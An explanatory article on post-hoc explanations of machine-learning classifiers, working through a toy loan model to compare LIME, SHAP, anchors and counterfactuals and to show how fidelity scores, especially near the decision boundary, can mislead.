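# Fidelity of explanations to a model's decision boundary, and what a score of 1.0 means for trust

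## Explaining a trained model after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of how a machine-learning model behaves. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models that few people can follow, and people affected by a decision often receive such an explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call post-hoc methods the most prominent way to obtain an explanation in high-stakes settings such as loans, graduate admissions and job interviews. Because the explanation is separate from the model, the two can disagree. Fidelity is the extent to which they agree, and a fidelity score of 1.0 means that no disagreement was found. Researchers dispute whether a useful explanation can reach that score and how much trust the score would justify.

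### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier takes a list of numbers describing a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes. It usually estimates a probability first, then compares it with a threshold to reach a decision. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes these two stages. The library's default threshold is 0.5.

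Take a bank that decides on loans from two numbers, an applicant's savings s and debt d, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its model computes

p(s, d) = (1 + s − d) / 2

as the probability that the applicant will repay, and approves the loan when p is above 0.5. A little algebra shows that this happens exactly when savings exceed debt. Every possible applicant is a point in a square, with savings along the bottom and debt up the side. The diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right splits the square in two: the model approves everyone below the line and refuses everyone on it or above it. That diagonal is the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision switches from one class to the other. An applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6 gets a probability of 0.4 and a refusal.

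The boundary depends on the threshold as much as on the formula. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.6, savings must exceed debt by more than 0.2, and the boundary moves down and to the right, although no applicant's p has changed. Users can have good reasons to change the threshold. Doctors who screen for tumours prefer false alarms to missed cancers, so they want a low threshold, and in a scikit-learn example the best threshold for an insurance model was around 0.02. An explanation of the probability therefore doesn't necessarily explain the decision. The direction of the scale is also a convention. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts want from explanations, the imaginary bank computes a risk score and grants credit when the score is below 0.5.

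### Why people explain models from outside

This loan model is one line of arithmetic, so it doesn't need a separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Explanation becomes a problem when people cannot read the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret.

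A model can be too complex to understand even for a reader with full access to it. A single prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications, and Christoph Molnar writes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, that a human has no chance of following the exact path from input to output. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) observe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that someone can read the code and check every coefficient and still find it very hard to understand how one prediction came about.

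Firms keep models secret for commercial reasons, and disputes over that secrecy sometimes reach the courts. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The customer asked for the logic behind the rating, but the firm declined to give details, claiming that its algorithm was a trade secret, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The ruling does not require firms to publish everything. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings,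 top EU court says* (2025) reports that firms must describe the "procedure and principles" they applied, and that an authority or a court weighs the interests on each side when a firm claims a trade secret.

There is also a reason of plain convenience. A method that only submits inputs and reads outputs works on any model, so the bank can replace its model next year and go on issuing explanations in the same format. Rudin thinks this convenience costs too much in high-stakes decisions and would have developers build models that people can read from the start. Where they have not done so, an outsider has to work by asking questions. Suppose, then, that the bank seals its loan model, and that an outsider can submit any pair of savings and debt and see what comes back. Because the true rule is known, it is possible to check what each kind of explanation gets right. (The arithmetic below assumes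 that applicants spread evenly over the square.)

### Kinds of explanation

The most direct approach is to build a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, and read that instead. A global surrogate is meant to cover all inputs. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* gives three steps: train the black box, collect its predictions on a dataset, and fit a readable model to those predictions. The surrogate therefore learns from the black box's predictions, not from whether anyone repaid a loan. For the loan model, a surrogate limited to a single cut-off on savings would be "approve if savings exceed 0.5", which matches the model's decision for 75% of applicants. The mismatches lie in two triangles beside the diagonal. For instance, the surrogate approves an applicant with savings of 0.6 and debt of 0.8, whom the model refuses. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) objects to global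 surrogates because users cannot easily tell where the simple model is faithful, and so draw wrong conclusions.

A local surrogate describes the model only near one applicant rather than across the whole square. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which the same three researchers introduced two years earlier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). For the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6, LIME works as follows.

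1. Perturb: invent a few thousand applicants by altering the two figures.
2. Query: submit each invented applicant to the model and record the probability.
3. Weight: give each one a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the real applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where the width σ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches.
4. Fit: find the linear formula, using at most K features, that comes closest to the recorded probabilities, with errors on heavily weighted applicants counting most.

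With σ set to 0.3, four of the invented applicants might look like this:

| Savings | Debt | Model's probability | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.425 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.71 | 0.004 |

A linear surrogate that can use both features recovers the bank's formula exactly, +0.5 for each unit of savings and −0.5 for each unit of debt, because the formula is itself linear. A surrogate limited to one feature does much worse. Fitted on debt alone, with the invented applicants spread evenly around the real one, it amounts to "approve if debt is below 0.4". It therefore rejects a nearby applicant with savings of 0.5 and debt of 0.45, whom the model approves.

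The public software for LIME differs from this sketch for tabular data. It first cuts each feature into bins so that the explanation can refer to a range ("savings between 0.25 and 0.5"). The surrogate's only input for each feature is whether an invented applicant falls in the same bin as the real one. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what this procedure converges to. For linear models, the weights are proportional to the model's true coefficients, and a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero. For models that partition the input space into boxes, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead.

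The width σ is harder to justify. The software sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and Molnar, in the chapter *LIME*, can find no reason for the 0.75. He shows an example in which a different width changes a feature's effect from positive to negative, and reports that just repeating the random sampling can change the explanation.

Feature attribution divides one output among the input features. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed, explains the gap between the model's average output, 0.5 for the loan model, and its output for this applicant, 0.4. Each feature is assigned the change in the expected output from learning its value. The applicant's savings are 0.1 below average, which lowers the expected probability by 0.05. Their debt is 0.1 above average, which lowers it by another 0.05. The two changes add up to the full gap of 0.1.

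The order in which one learns the values doesn't matter with a linear formula, but it does when the output to explain is the decision itself, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Half of all applicants get a loan, so the starting point is again 0.5. Among applicants with savings of 0.4, 40% have a lower debt, so learning the savings first lowers the expectation by 0.1, and learning the debt then lowers it by the remaining 0.4. Learning the debt first swaps the two shares. SHAP averages over the possible orders and gives each feature −0.25, its Shapley value, which comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties: the shares sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as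 before or more.

The attributions still depend on the comparison each method makes. For the same applicant and the same probability of 0.4, LIME with four equal bins and an ordinary least-squares fit gives savings and debt −0.083 each, where SHAP gave −0.05. Neither value is a mistake, because LIME compares the applicant's bin with the other three bins, and SHAP compares the applicant with the average.

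An anchor is an if-then rule that covers the applicant and is meant to guarantee the model's decision wherever the rule holds. *Anchors*, by Ribeiro and colleagues, describes a search that starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. On the loan model, the empty rule covers everybody, and the model refuses half of them. Adding "debt is at least 0.6" raises the share of refusals to 80%. Adding "savings are at most 0.4" raises it to 100%, since everyone who satisfies both conditions has more debt than savings. An anchor's precision is the share of covered cases that receive the same decision. Ribeiro and colleagues accept a rule once they are confident that its precision reaches a level chosen in advance, 95% in their experiments. Among the rules that qualify, they prefer the one that covers the most cases. They also ran the method on real loans from the website Lending Club,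 using a model that combined 400 decision trees. One anchor predicted a bad loan if the FICO credit score was 649 or lower. For a middling applicant, the rule also needed the size of the loan. An anchor doesn't apply to anyone outside its conditions, but a reader can see what those conditions are.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that receives a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who learns that the bank refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have granted it on £45,000. They meant such statements to help applicants understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without requiring the bank to reveal its algorithm. Ideally the change is as small as possible. For the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6, the shortest way across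 the diagonal is to raise savings and cut debt by slightly more than 0.1 each. Someone who cannot pay off any debt would need a different counterfactual, with savings just above 0.6, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several. In practice the search is often heuristic and may return a point much farther away than the nearest one. For example, savings of 1 and no debt would also get the loan, but knowing this would be of little help to the applicant.

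Of these explanations, only the surrogates are themselves models, so anyone can compare their answer for each new applicant with the bank's. Rudin describes an explanation in general as a second model built to reproduce "most of the behavior" of the black box, which means the two can disagree. The one-line surrogate for the loan model replicates 75% of the decisions, and a person in one of the two triangles who relies on it will wrongly predict the bank's answer. A reader therefore has to decide how much disagreement to accept.

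## What fidelity means, and what it does not

Measuring that disagreement requires the model f, the surrogate g and a set of inputs on which to compare them. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity as "agreement between a surrogate and its target under a specified evaluation distribution". The evaluation distribution determines which inputs count and how much weight each one gets. The rule "approve if savings exceed 0.5" had a fidelity of 75% to the loan model for applicants spread evenly over the square. If every applicant's savings and debt added up to 1, the same rule would score 100%, so a fidelity score means little unless the distribution is reported with it.

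Fidelity compares only the outputs of f and g, so anyone who can query the sealed loan model can compute a score without seeing its formula or waiting to find out who repaid. But the score doesn't show whether g is right about borrowers or whether it relies on the same features as f. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that matching predictions did not imply matching feature attributions.

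### Where the term comes from

The term "fidelity" comes from research in the 1990s on extracting readable rules from trained neural networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed this work in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* because they thought networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their decisions. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) summarises their four criteria for judging extracted rules. Fidelity is how well the rules mimic the network, and accuracy is how well they classify new cases. Consistency is whether different training sessions produce rules that classify test cases the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

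A year later, Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an algorithm that pursued fidelity directly. TREPAN turns a network into a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in a class. It starts from a single node and uses the network as an oracle, which labels the training examples and as many invented ones as the algorithm needs. At each step it expands the node with the largest value of

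reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. A node that 10% of cases reach, with agreement of only 50%, scores 0.05. It therefore gets expanded before a node that 40% of cases reach with agreement of 90%, which scores 0.04.

Craven and Shavlik defined the fidelity of the finished tree as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network choose the same class. In the thesis that came out of this work, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), Craven gives two reasons for using test examples. TREPAN has not seen them, so the estimate is unbiased, and they come from the domain's real distribution, so common cases count for more than rare ones. Craven did not expect scores of 100%. TREPAN's design rests on the conjecture that in many domains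 no concise description has perfect fidelity.

### What 1.0 means in each formula

The share of matching labels is still in use, but many other measures now go by the name of fidelity, and a perfect score doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. Consider a timid surrogate for the loan model,

g(s, d) = 0.5 + (s − d) / 4.

Like the bank's formula, it crosses 0.5 exactly where savings equal debt. It just moves away from 0.5 half as fast.

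| Savings | Debt | Model's probability | Surrogate's probability | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.450 | refuse |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.513 | approve |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.700 | approve |

The decisions agree for every applicant in the square, including these three, so label fidelity is 1.0. The probabilities differ, and how bad the mismatch looks depends on the formula used to measure it.

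*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) measures fidelity with R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. R² has a maximum of 1 and no minimum, and it is negative when the surrogate does worse than a constant set at the model's average output. *BELLATREX* (Dedja, Nakano and colleagues, 2022) uses one minus the distance between the surrogate's output and the model's for a single case. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses matching labels for classifiers and one minus the average relative error for numerical outputs.

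Other researchers report a loss, where lower is better and 0 is perfect. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* uses the mean squared difference between probabilities. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses its square root (RMSE), computed on 50,000 synthetic points. For classifiers, *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the class probabilities. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists other options, including correlation.

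The last column below scores the timid surrogate over the whole square.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect score | Timid surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | share of inputs on which f and g choose the same class | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation of f and g | 1 | 1.00 |
| One minus distance | 1 − absolute gap between f and g, here averaged over inputs | 1 | 0.92 |
| One minus relative error | 1 − average of (absolute gap ÷ the larger output) | 1 | 0.83 |
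| R² | 1 − mean of (f − g)² ÷ variance of f | 1 | 0.75 |
| RMSE | square root of the mean of (f − g)² | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared error | mean of (f − g)² | 0 | 0.010 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | half the sum over classes of (√f − √g)², averaged over inputs | 0 | 0.007 |

An applicant who only wants to know whether the bank will approve the loan can rely on the timid surrogate completely as long as the threshold stays at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.6, the surrogate requires savings to exceed debt by 0.4, twice the margin that the model requires, and label fidelity drops from 1.0 to 0.86. A surrogate with an R² of 1, or an RMSE of 0, gives the same probability as the model on every input in the test, so the labels match at any threshold. A correlation of 1.0 doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires one output to be a rising straight-line function of the other.

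Fidelity scores are easy to misread when they measure loss. Seppäläinen and colleagues call their loss "fidelity" and remark that, somewhat paradoxically, lower fidelity is better. On their scale for classifiers, a fidelity of 1.0 would mean that f and g were certain of different classes on every input, which is the worst possible result.

The meaning of a fidelity score also depends on how many inputs it was computed over. Dedja and colleagues explain a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, by selecting up to three of its rules for each case. Their method tries several settings per case and keeps the one with the highest fidelity. A score of 1.0 then means that the chosen rules reproduce the forest's output for that one case, which is fairly easy. On the loan model, a surrogate that outputs 0.4 for every applicant scores 1.0 for the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt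 of 0.6, but its R² over the whole square is −0.24.

A fidelity score averaged over many inputs can hide a failure on a small class. Suppose a bank's model refuses 5 applicants in 100. A surrogate that approves everyone then has a label fidelity of 95% but is wrong about every refusal. According to *Unifying VXAI*, some researchers therefore compute fidelity for each class separately.

### Fidelity and accuracy

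Unlike fidelity, accuracy measures how often a model's answers match what happened, such as whether a borrower repaid. The two measures are linked, and the link is easy to derive when there are two classes.

On every input where f and g agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these inputs contribute nothing to a difference in accuracy. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The accuracy of g minus the accuracy of f is therefore the share of inputs on which only g is right, minus the share on which only f is right. Those two shares add up to the total disagreement, which is one minus the label fidelity. So

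|accuracy of g − accuracy of f| ≤ 1 − label fidelity,

provided all three figures refer to the same inputs. If a model is 90% accurate and a surrogate has 95% fidelity to it, the surrogate's accuracy lies between 85% and 95%. It gets 95% if it is right in every disagreement and 85% if it is wrong in every one. (With more than two classes both can be wrong in different ways, which only shrinks the gap, so the bound still holds.)

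Craven and Shavlik's experiments with TREPAN show where real surrogates fall within this range. The last column gives the accuracy of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a decision tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Extracted tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity | C4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
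| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Party of US representatives | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 89.2% |

For heart disease, the tree and the network disagree on 5.9% of patients, and their accuracies differ by 2.7 points. This means that only the network was right for about 4.3% of patients and only the tree for about 1.6%, so the tree lost some fidelity by avoiding the network's mistakes. On the promoter task, which is to recognise stretches of DNA that switch genes on, the tree's predictions matched the true labels more often than they matched the network's predictions.

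Zhou turned this tension into a general argument, the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Suppose the network misclassifies a case. Rules that copy the mistake gain fidelity and lose accuracy, and rules that avoid it do the opposite. At 100% fidelity, the rules are exactly as accurate as the network, because they make the same mistakes. Zhou thought researchers ran into the dilemma because they were confusing two goals. One is to get an accurate, readable classifier, using the network only as a means, and researchers with this goal should ignore fidelity. The other is to learn how the network behaves. Researchers with that goal should ignore accuracy, and shouldn't count it as a success if the rules turn out to be more accurate than the network.

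Post-hoc explanation aims to explain the model's actual decisions, whether or not they are right. If a bank's model refuses a reliable borrower, a surrogate that explains an approval is no use to that borrower, even if approval would have been sensible.

Equal accuracy doesn't establish fidelity either. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of inputs if their mistakes don't overlap. Munoz and colleagues therefore measure separately how much accuracy the surrogate loses and how often its predictions match the model's.

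### When a faithful surrogate predicts badly

*Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studies the gap between fidelity and accuracy for neural networks that predict a number rather than a class. It measures fidelity with the linearity score, the R² between the network's predictions and those of a linear surrogate trained to mimic them. A score of 1 would mean that the network computes a linear formula.

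Eshbaugh used one synthetic dataset, a wavy curve (x · sin x) with added noise, and three real ones: medical insurance costs, concrete strength, and California house values. Each dataset had three models: the network, its linear surrogate, and a linear baseline trained directly on the data. The R² values in the last three columns measure accuracy, meaning agreement with the true outcomes.

| Dataset | Linearity score | Network's R² | Surrogate's R² | Baseline's R² |
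|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | −0.011 | 0.976 | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| Medical insurance | 0.919 | 0.867 | 0.7835 | 0.7836 |
| Concrete | 0.666 | 0.859 | 0.582 | 0.594 |
| California housing | 0.697 | 0.791 | 0.566 | 0.576 |

The abstract of *Faithful to What?*, another version of the paper, highlights the comparison with the baseline: in several cases, surrogates with high fidelity predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. The table bears this out, but the margins are tiny. On the insurance data the two are tied for practical purposes. (Eshbaugh's discussion gives the insurance surrogate an R² of 0.6659, which would be a heavy defeat. That figure is the linearity score of the concrete network, and the average over five runs was 0.7832, so it is probably a slip.)

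We should also expect a linear surrogate for the network to predict outcomes slightly worse than ordinary linear regression does. Regression finds the linear formula with the smallest squared error on the training data, so the surrogate cannot beat it there and could do better on new data only by luck. If the network has learned the average outcome well, though, fitting a line to its predictions gives almost the same line as fitting one to the outcomes.

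The comparison with the network seems more informative to me than the comparison with the baseline would suggest.

The insurance surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's output, but the network's whole advantage over linear regression, 0.867 against 0.784, is in the part the surrogate misses. Someone who reads the surrogate will therefore learn nothing about why the network predicts better. A score of 0.92 also leaves a larger error than it suggests. Because R² uses squared errors, the typical gap between surrogate and network is the square root of 0.08, or more than a quarter of the standard deviation of the network's output. The concrete and housing surrogates, at about 0.67 and 0.70, hardly count as high-fidelity.

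In contrast, TREPAN's extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. Craven and Shavlik's account of tree learning suggests why. An ordinary algorithm has fewer examples left as it moves down the tree, so it often chooses the lower questions badly, whereas TREPAN can use the network to label as many new examples as it needs. A linear formula with few coefficients benefits much less from extra examples.

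### Stability and plausibility

An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same after a small change, such as a new random sample or a slightly different applicant. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure stability across random samples by generating several explanations of the same case and averaging the cosine similarity between their lists of feature weights. The average is 1 when the weights always point in the same direction. They apply the same formula to neighbouring cases and call the result regularity. Seppäläinen and colleagues take the local surrogate for one case and measure its loss on that case's five nearest neighbours.

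An explanation method can have perfect fidelity and still be very unstable. For the applicants whose savings and debt add up to 1, "approve if savings exceed 0.5" and "approve if debt is below 0.5" both match every decision the bank makes. A method that picked one of these rules at random would always have a fidelity of 1.0, but some applicants would get an explanation based only on savings and others one based only on debt. The cosine similarity between those two explanations is 0. Something similar happens with real data, where Seppäläinen and colleagues note that many local surrogates can fit the same case about equally well.

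It is even easier for a method to be stable without being faithful. Over the full square, a method that gives everyone the savings rule never changes its explanation, but it gets a quarter of the decisions wrong. Where the model changes abruptly between neighbouring applicants, a faithful explanation has to change too.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. Munoz and colleagues distinguish subjective measures, such as trust, understanding and satisfaction, which require asking users, from computational measures, such as fidelity, which require only a formula. An applicant might well find the savings rule convincing, since banks prefer applicants with savings. Conversely, suppose a faulty model refused everyone whose customer number ended in 7. A faithful explanation would sound absurd to the applicant, but the bank's auditors would need to hear it.

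## Measuring agreement at the decision boundary

An explanation of a decision has to place the decision boundary correctly, because the boundary determines both the decision and what would have changed it. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, argue that explanations of classifiers should depend only on this boundary. Someone refused a mortgage may not care whether a better credit score would have lowered their estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but they probably do care what would have changed the bank's decision. Most fidelity scores, however, are averages over many inputs, most of which may be far from the boundary.

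### How an average hides the boundary

Suppose the bank lowers the threshold of its loan model from 0.5 to 0.07. It then refuses only applicants whose debt exceeds their savings by at least 0.86. These applicants occupy about 1% of the square, in the upper left corner. A surrogate that approves everyone, which scored 95% when the bank refused 5 applicants in 100, now scores 99%. It has no decision boundary, so it cannot be used to explain a refusal. Another surrogate might refuse the 1% in the opposite corner, who have high savings and almost no debt. Its fidelity would still be 98%, even though its boundary is about as far from the true one as the square allows.

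Some measures compare the boundaries themselves, but such measures are harder to compute and display, according to *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for building surrogates from one-question decision trees.

The problem doesn't go away when the classes are balanced. Christopher Burger's *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* gives the general formula. Divide the inputs into regions that don't overlap, A₁ to A_K. Then

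D(g, f) = μ(A₁) · D₁(g, f) + … + μ(A_K) · D_K(g, f),

where D is the overall disagreement, D_k is the disagreement within region k, and μ(A_k) is the share of the evaluation distribution that falls in that region. The formula holds for any average, whether of squared differences, as in Burger's tests, or of mismatched labels.

With the bank's threshold back at 0.5, the rule "approve if savings exceed 0.5" gets 25% of decisions wrong over the whole square. The strip along the diagonal where savings and debt differ by less than 0.1 holds 19% of applicants, and the rule is wrong for about 47% of them, hardly better than tossing a coin. Elsewhere it is wrong about 20% of the time, which brings the overall error to 25% (0.19 × 0.47 + 0.81 × 0.20). An applicant in the strip, whose case could easily have gone the other way, learns almost nothing from the rule, and you can't tell this from the overall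 score of 75%.

### Burger's test near the boundary

Burger measured how large this effect can be for a trained network. The experiment used 2,000 points from two moons, a standard toy problem in which two classes form interlocking crescents, so the boundary between them has to curve. The model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. To get inputs almost on the decision boundary, Burger searched a fine grid for points where the network's probability lay between 0.49 and 0.51, and picked 50 of them at random to explain.

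Burger drew 3,000 random points around each target from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, recorded the network's decisions, and fitted a logistic regression, whose boundary is a straight line. Burger then tested the regression on another 4,500 points. The results below are averages over the 50 targets.

| Distance from target | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
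|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The squared disagreement is twice as large near the target as it is overall. The typical error in probability is about 0.33 near the target and 0.23 overall. At the targets, where the network is almost exactly undecided, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference (the squared disagreement near the target was 0.1093), so the loss of detail in the labels does not explain the error.

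The overall score hides the problem because the sampling puts so few test points close to the target, whatever the model. In two dimensions, a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 puts about 4.4% of its points within 0.3 of the centre. With ten features, fewer than two points in a billion would fall within that radius.

The last column of the table compares the surrogate with a reference predictor r:

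Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f).

A skill of 1 means that the surrogate agrees exactly with the model, 0 means that it does no better than the reference, and a negative value means that it does worse. Burger used a constant reference, the network's average output over the points used for fitting, so skill is almost the same as R² over the whole neighbourhood. Near the target, the surrogate removes only about a quarter of the constant's error. Even that slightly overstates how well the surrogate does there, because a constant set to the average output near the target would have a smaller error.

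The reference also corrects for the high fidelities in the example of the bank that refuses 1% of applicants. If r is "approve everyone", the surrogate that approves everyone has a skill of 0, and the one that refuses the wrong corner has a skill of −1, even though their fidelities are 99% and 98%.

Burger's neighbourhoods were wide, which partly explains the result. The two crescents together are only about three units across, so each surrogate had to fit one straight line to much of the dataset. Narrower neighbourhoods could help, but *s-LIME* found that LIME's surrogate can degenerate as the neighbourhood width σ approaches zero. LIME draws its points from all over the input space, so when σ is very small, hardly any of them carry weight, which probably leaves too little to fit.

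### Inputs that could not exist

The evaluation distribution can also be wrong because it includes impossible cases. In a second experiment, Burger used age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours from the Adult dataset of US census records. Adding independent normal noise to real records produced impossible ones in 72.9% of cases, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. Most people have neither, so for them the noise makes each figure negative half the time, and at least one of the two negative three-quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features was no better, at 73.2%. Resampling similar real records produced no impossible cases.

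The 73% figure does not apply to LIME. When Burger ran LIME's own generator on six features of the same dataset, four of them categories such as occupation, only 0.2% of the invented people were impossible. But a detector for unusual records flagged 36% of the invented people, compared with 10% of real people it had not seen before.

Burger then tested whether more realistic sampling gives a better surrogate, scoring each surrogate on the 50 real records nearest to the person whose prediction it explained. The squared disagreement with a random forest was 0.017 for surrogates from LIME's own sampling and 0.006 for surrogates from resampled real records. The two samplers differ in several ways, including how far from the person they sample, so realism may not explain the lower disagreement. Shuffling the resampled records to break up the correlations between features left the disagreement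 at 0.006 to 0.007, but it changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of explanations, compared with 8% when only a new sample was drawn. Fidelity therefore needs to be tested separately, on records like those of the people who will receive the explanations.

### Sampling around the boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, thought that LIME's surrogates missed the model's boundary near the point being explained. They plotted the surrogates for three points of a two-moons dataset, with a random forest as the model. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes, close to the overall trend of the data, because features that mattered across the whole dataset had hidden the effect of those that mattered locally.

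Their alternative first finds the boundary by generating points in a growing sphere around the input until one receives a different decision. It then draws a new sample evenly from a ball around that point and fits the surrogate to this sample, which is likely to contain both classes. For the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6, the sample would be centred near (0.5, 0.5), on the diagonal.

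Laugel and colleagues compared the methods by scoring each surrogate within a ball around the explained input. The ball's radius was 5% of the distance from that input to the farthest point in the dataset. The model being explained was a random forest of 200 trees.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME with a tuned width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
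| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A better width for LIME improved fidelity only a little, and lowered it on the tennis data, so where the sample is taken seems to matter more than its size.

The scores in the table, however, are AUC values. AUC is the chance that the surrogate scores a random approved case higher than a random refused one, regardless of where the surrogate's threshold is. A surrogate for the loan model that approved applicants only if their savings exceeded their debt by at least 0.3 would rank every applicant correctly and get an AUC of 1.0, but it would wrongly refuse about a quarter of them. A high AUC therefore shows that the surrogate's boundary points in the right direction, but it may be in the wrong place. The test also needs a ball large enough to reach the boundary, as Laugel and colleagues acknowledge. In a smaller ball,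 every applicant gets the same decision and AUC is undefined.

Filling a ball with points becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because the number of points needed rises exponentially. Vlassopoulos and colleagues avoid this in two ways. They find the boundary by taking the nearest training cases with the opposite decision and repeatedly halving the line between each of them and the explained input. Between the refused applicant at (0.4, 0.6) and an approved one at (0.7, 0.3), the midpoint (0.55, 0.45) is approved, so the search continues in the half nearer the refused applicant and soon closes in on (0.5, 0.5). They build the sample by varying the features so that most points differ noticeably from the boundary point in only some features. In their tests on standard tabular datasets, this approximated the nearest stretch of boundary better than LIME did. But the method needs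 training data, which an outsider often lacks, and it can miss a nearer stretch of boundary that none of its search lines cross.

### Comparing counterfactuals

One can also test the boundary directly by comparing how far an input has to move to change the surrogate's decision with how far it has to move to change the model's. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) introduces CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression), a method built around this test. CLEAR changes one feature at a time, in small steps, until the model's decision flips. It then solves the surrogate's equation for the value of that feature at which the surrogate's decision flips. The distance between the two values is the fidelity error.

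In White and d'Avila Garcez's worked example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. According to the surrogate, the patient's glucose would have to fall by 0.512 on a standardised scale to reach the boundary. The network's decision flipped after a fall of 0.557, so the error was 0.045. They count an error below 0.25 as a success and report the percentage of successes.

| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with the true crossings added to its training data |
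|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris flowers | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column favors CLEAR because it tests the surrogate on the same crossings that were partly used to fit it. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and CLEAR still does much better there. White and d'Avila Garcez anticipate the objection that LIME wasn't designed for this test. They reply that a satisfactory explanation must include what would have happened if things had been different, a requirement they take from the philosopher James Woodward.

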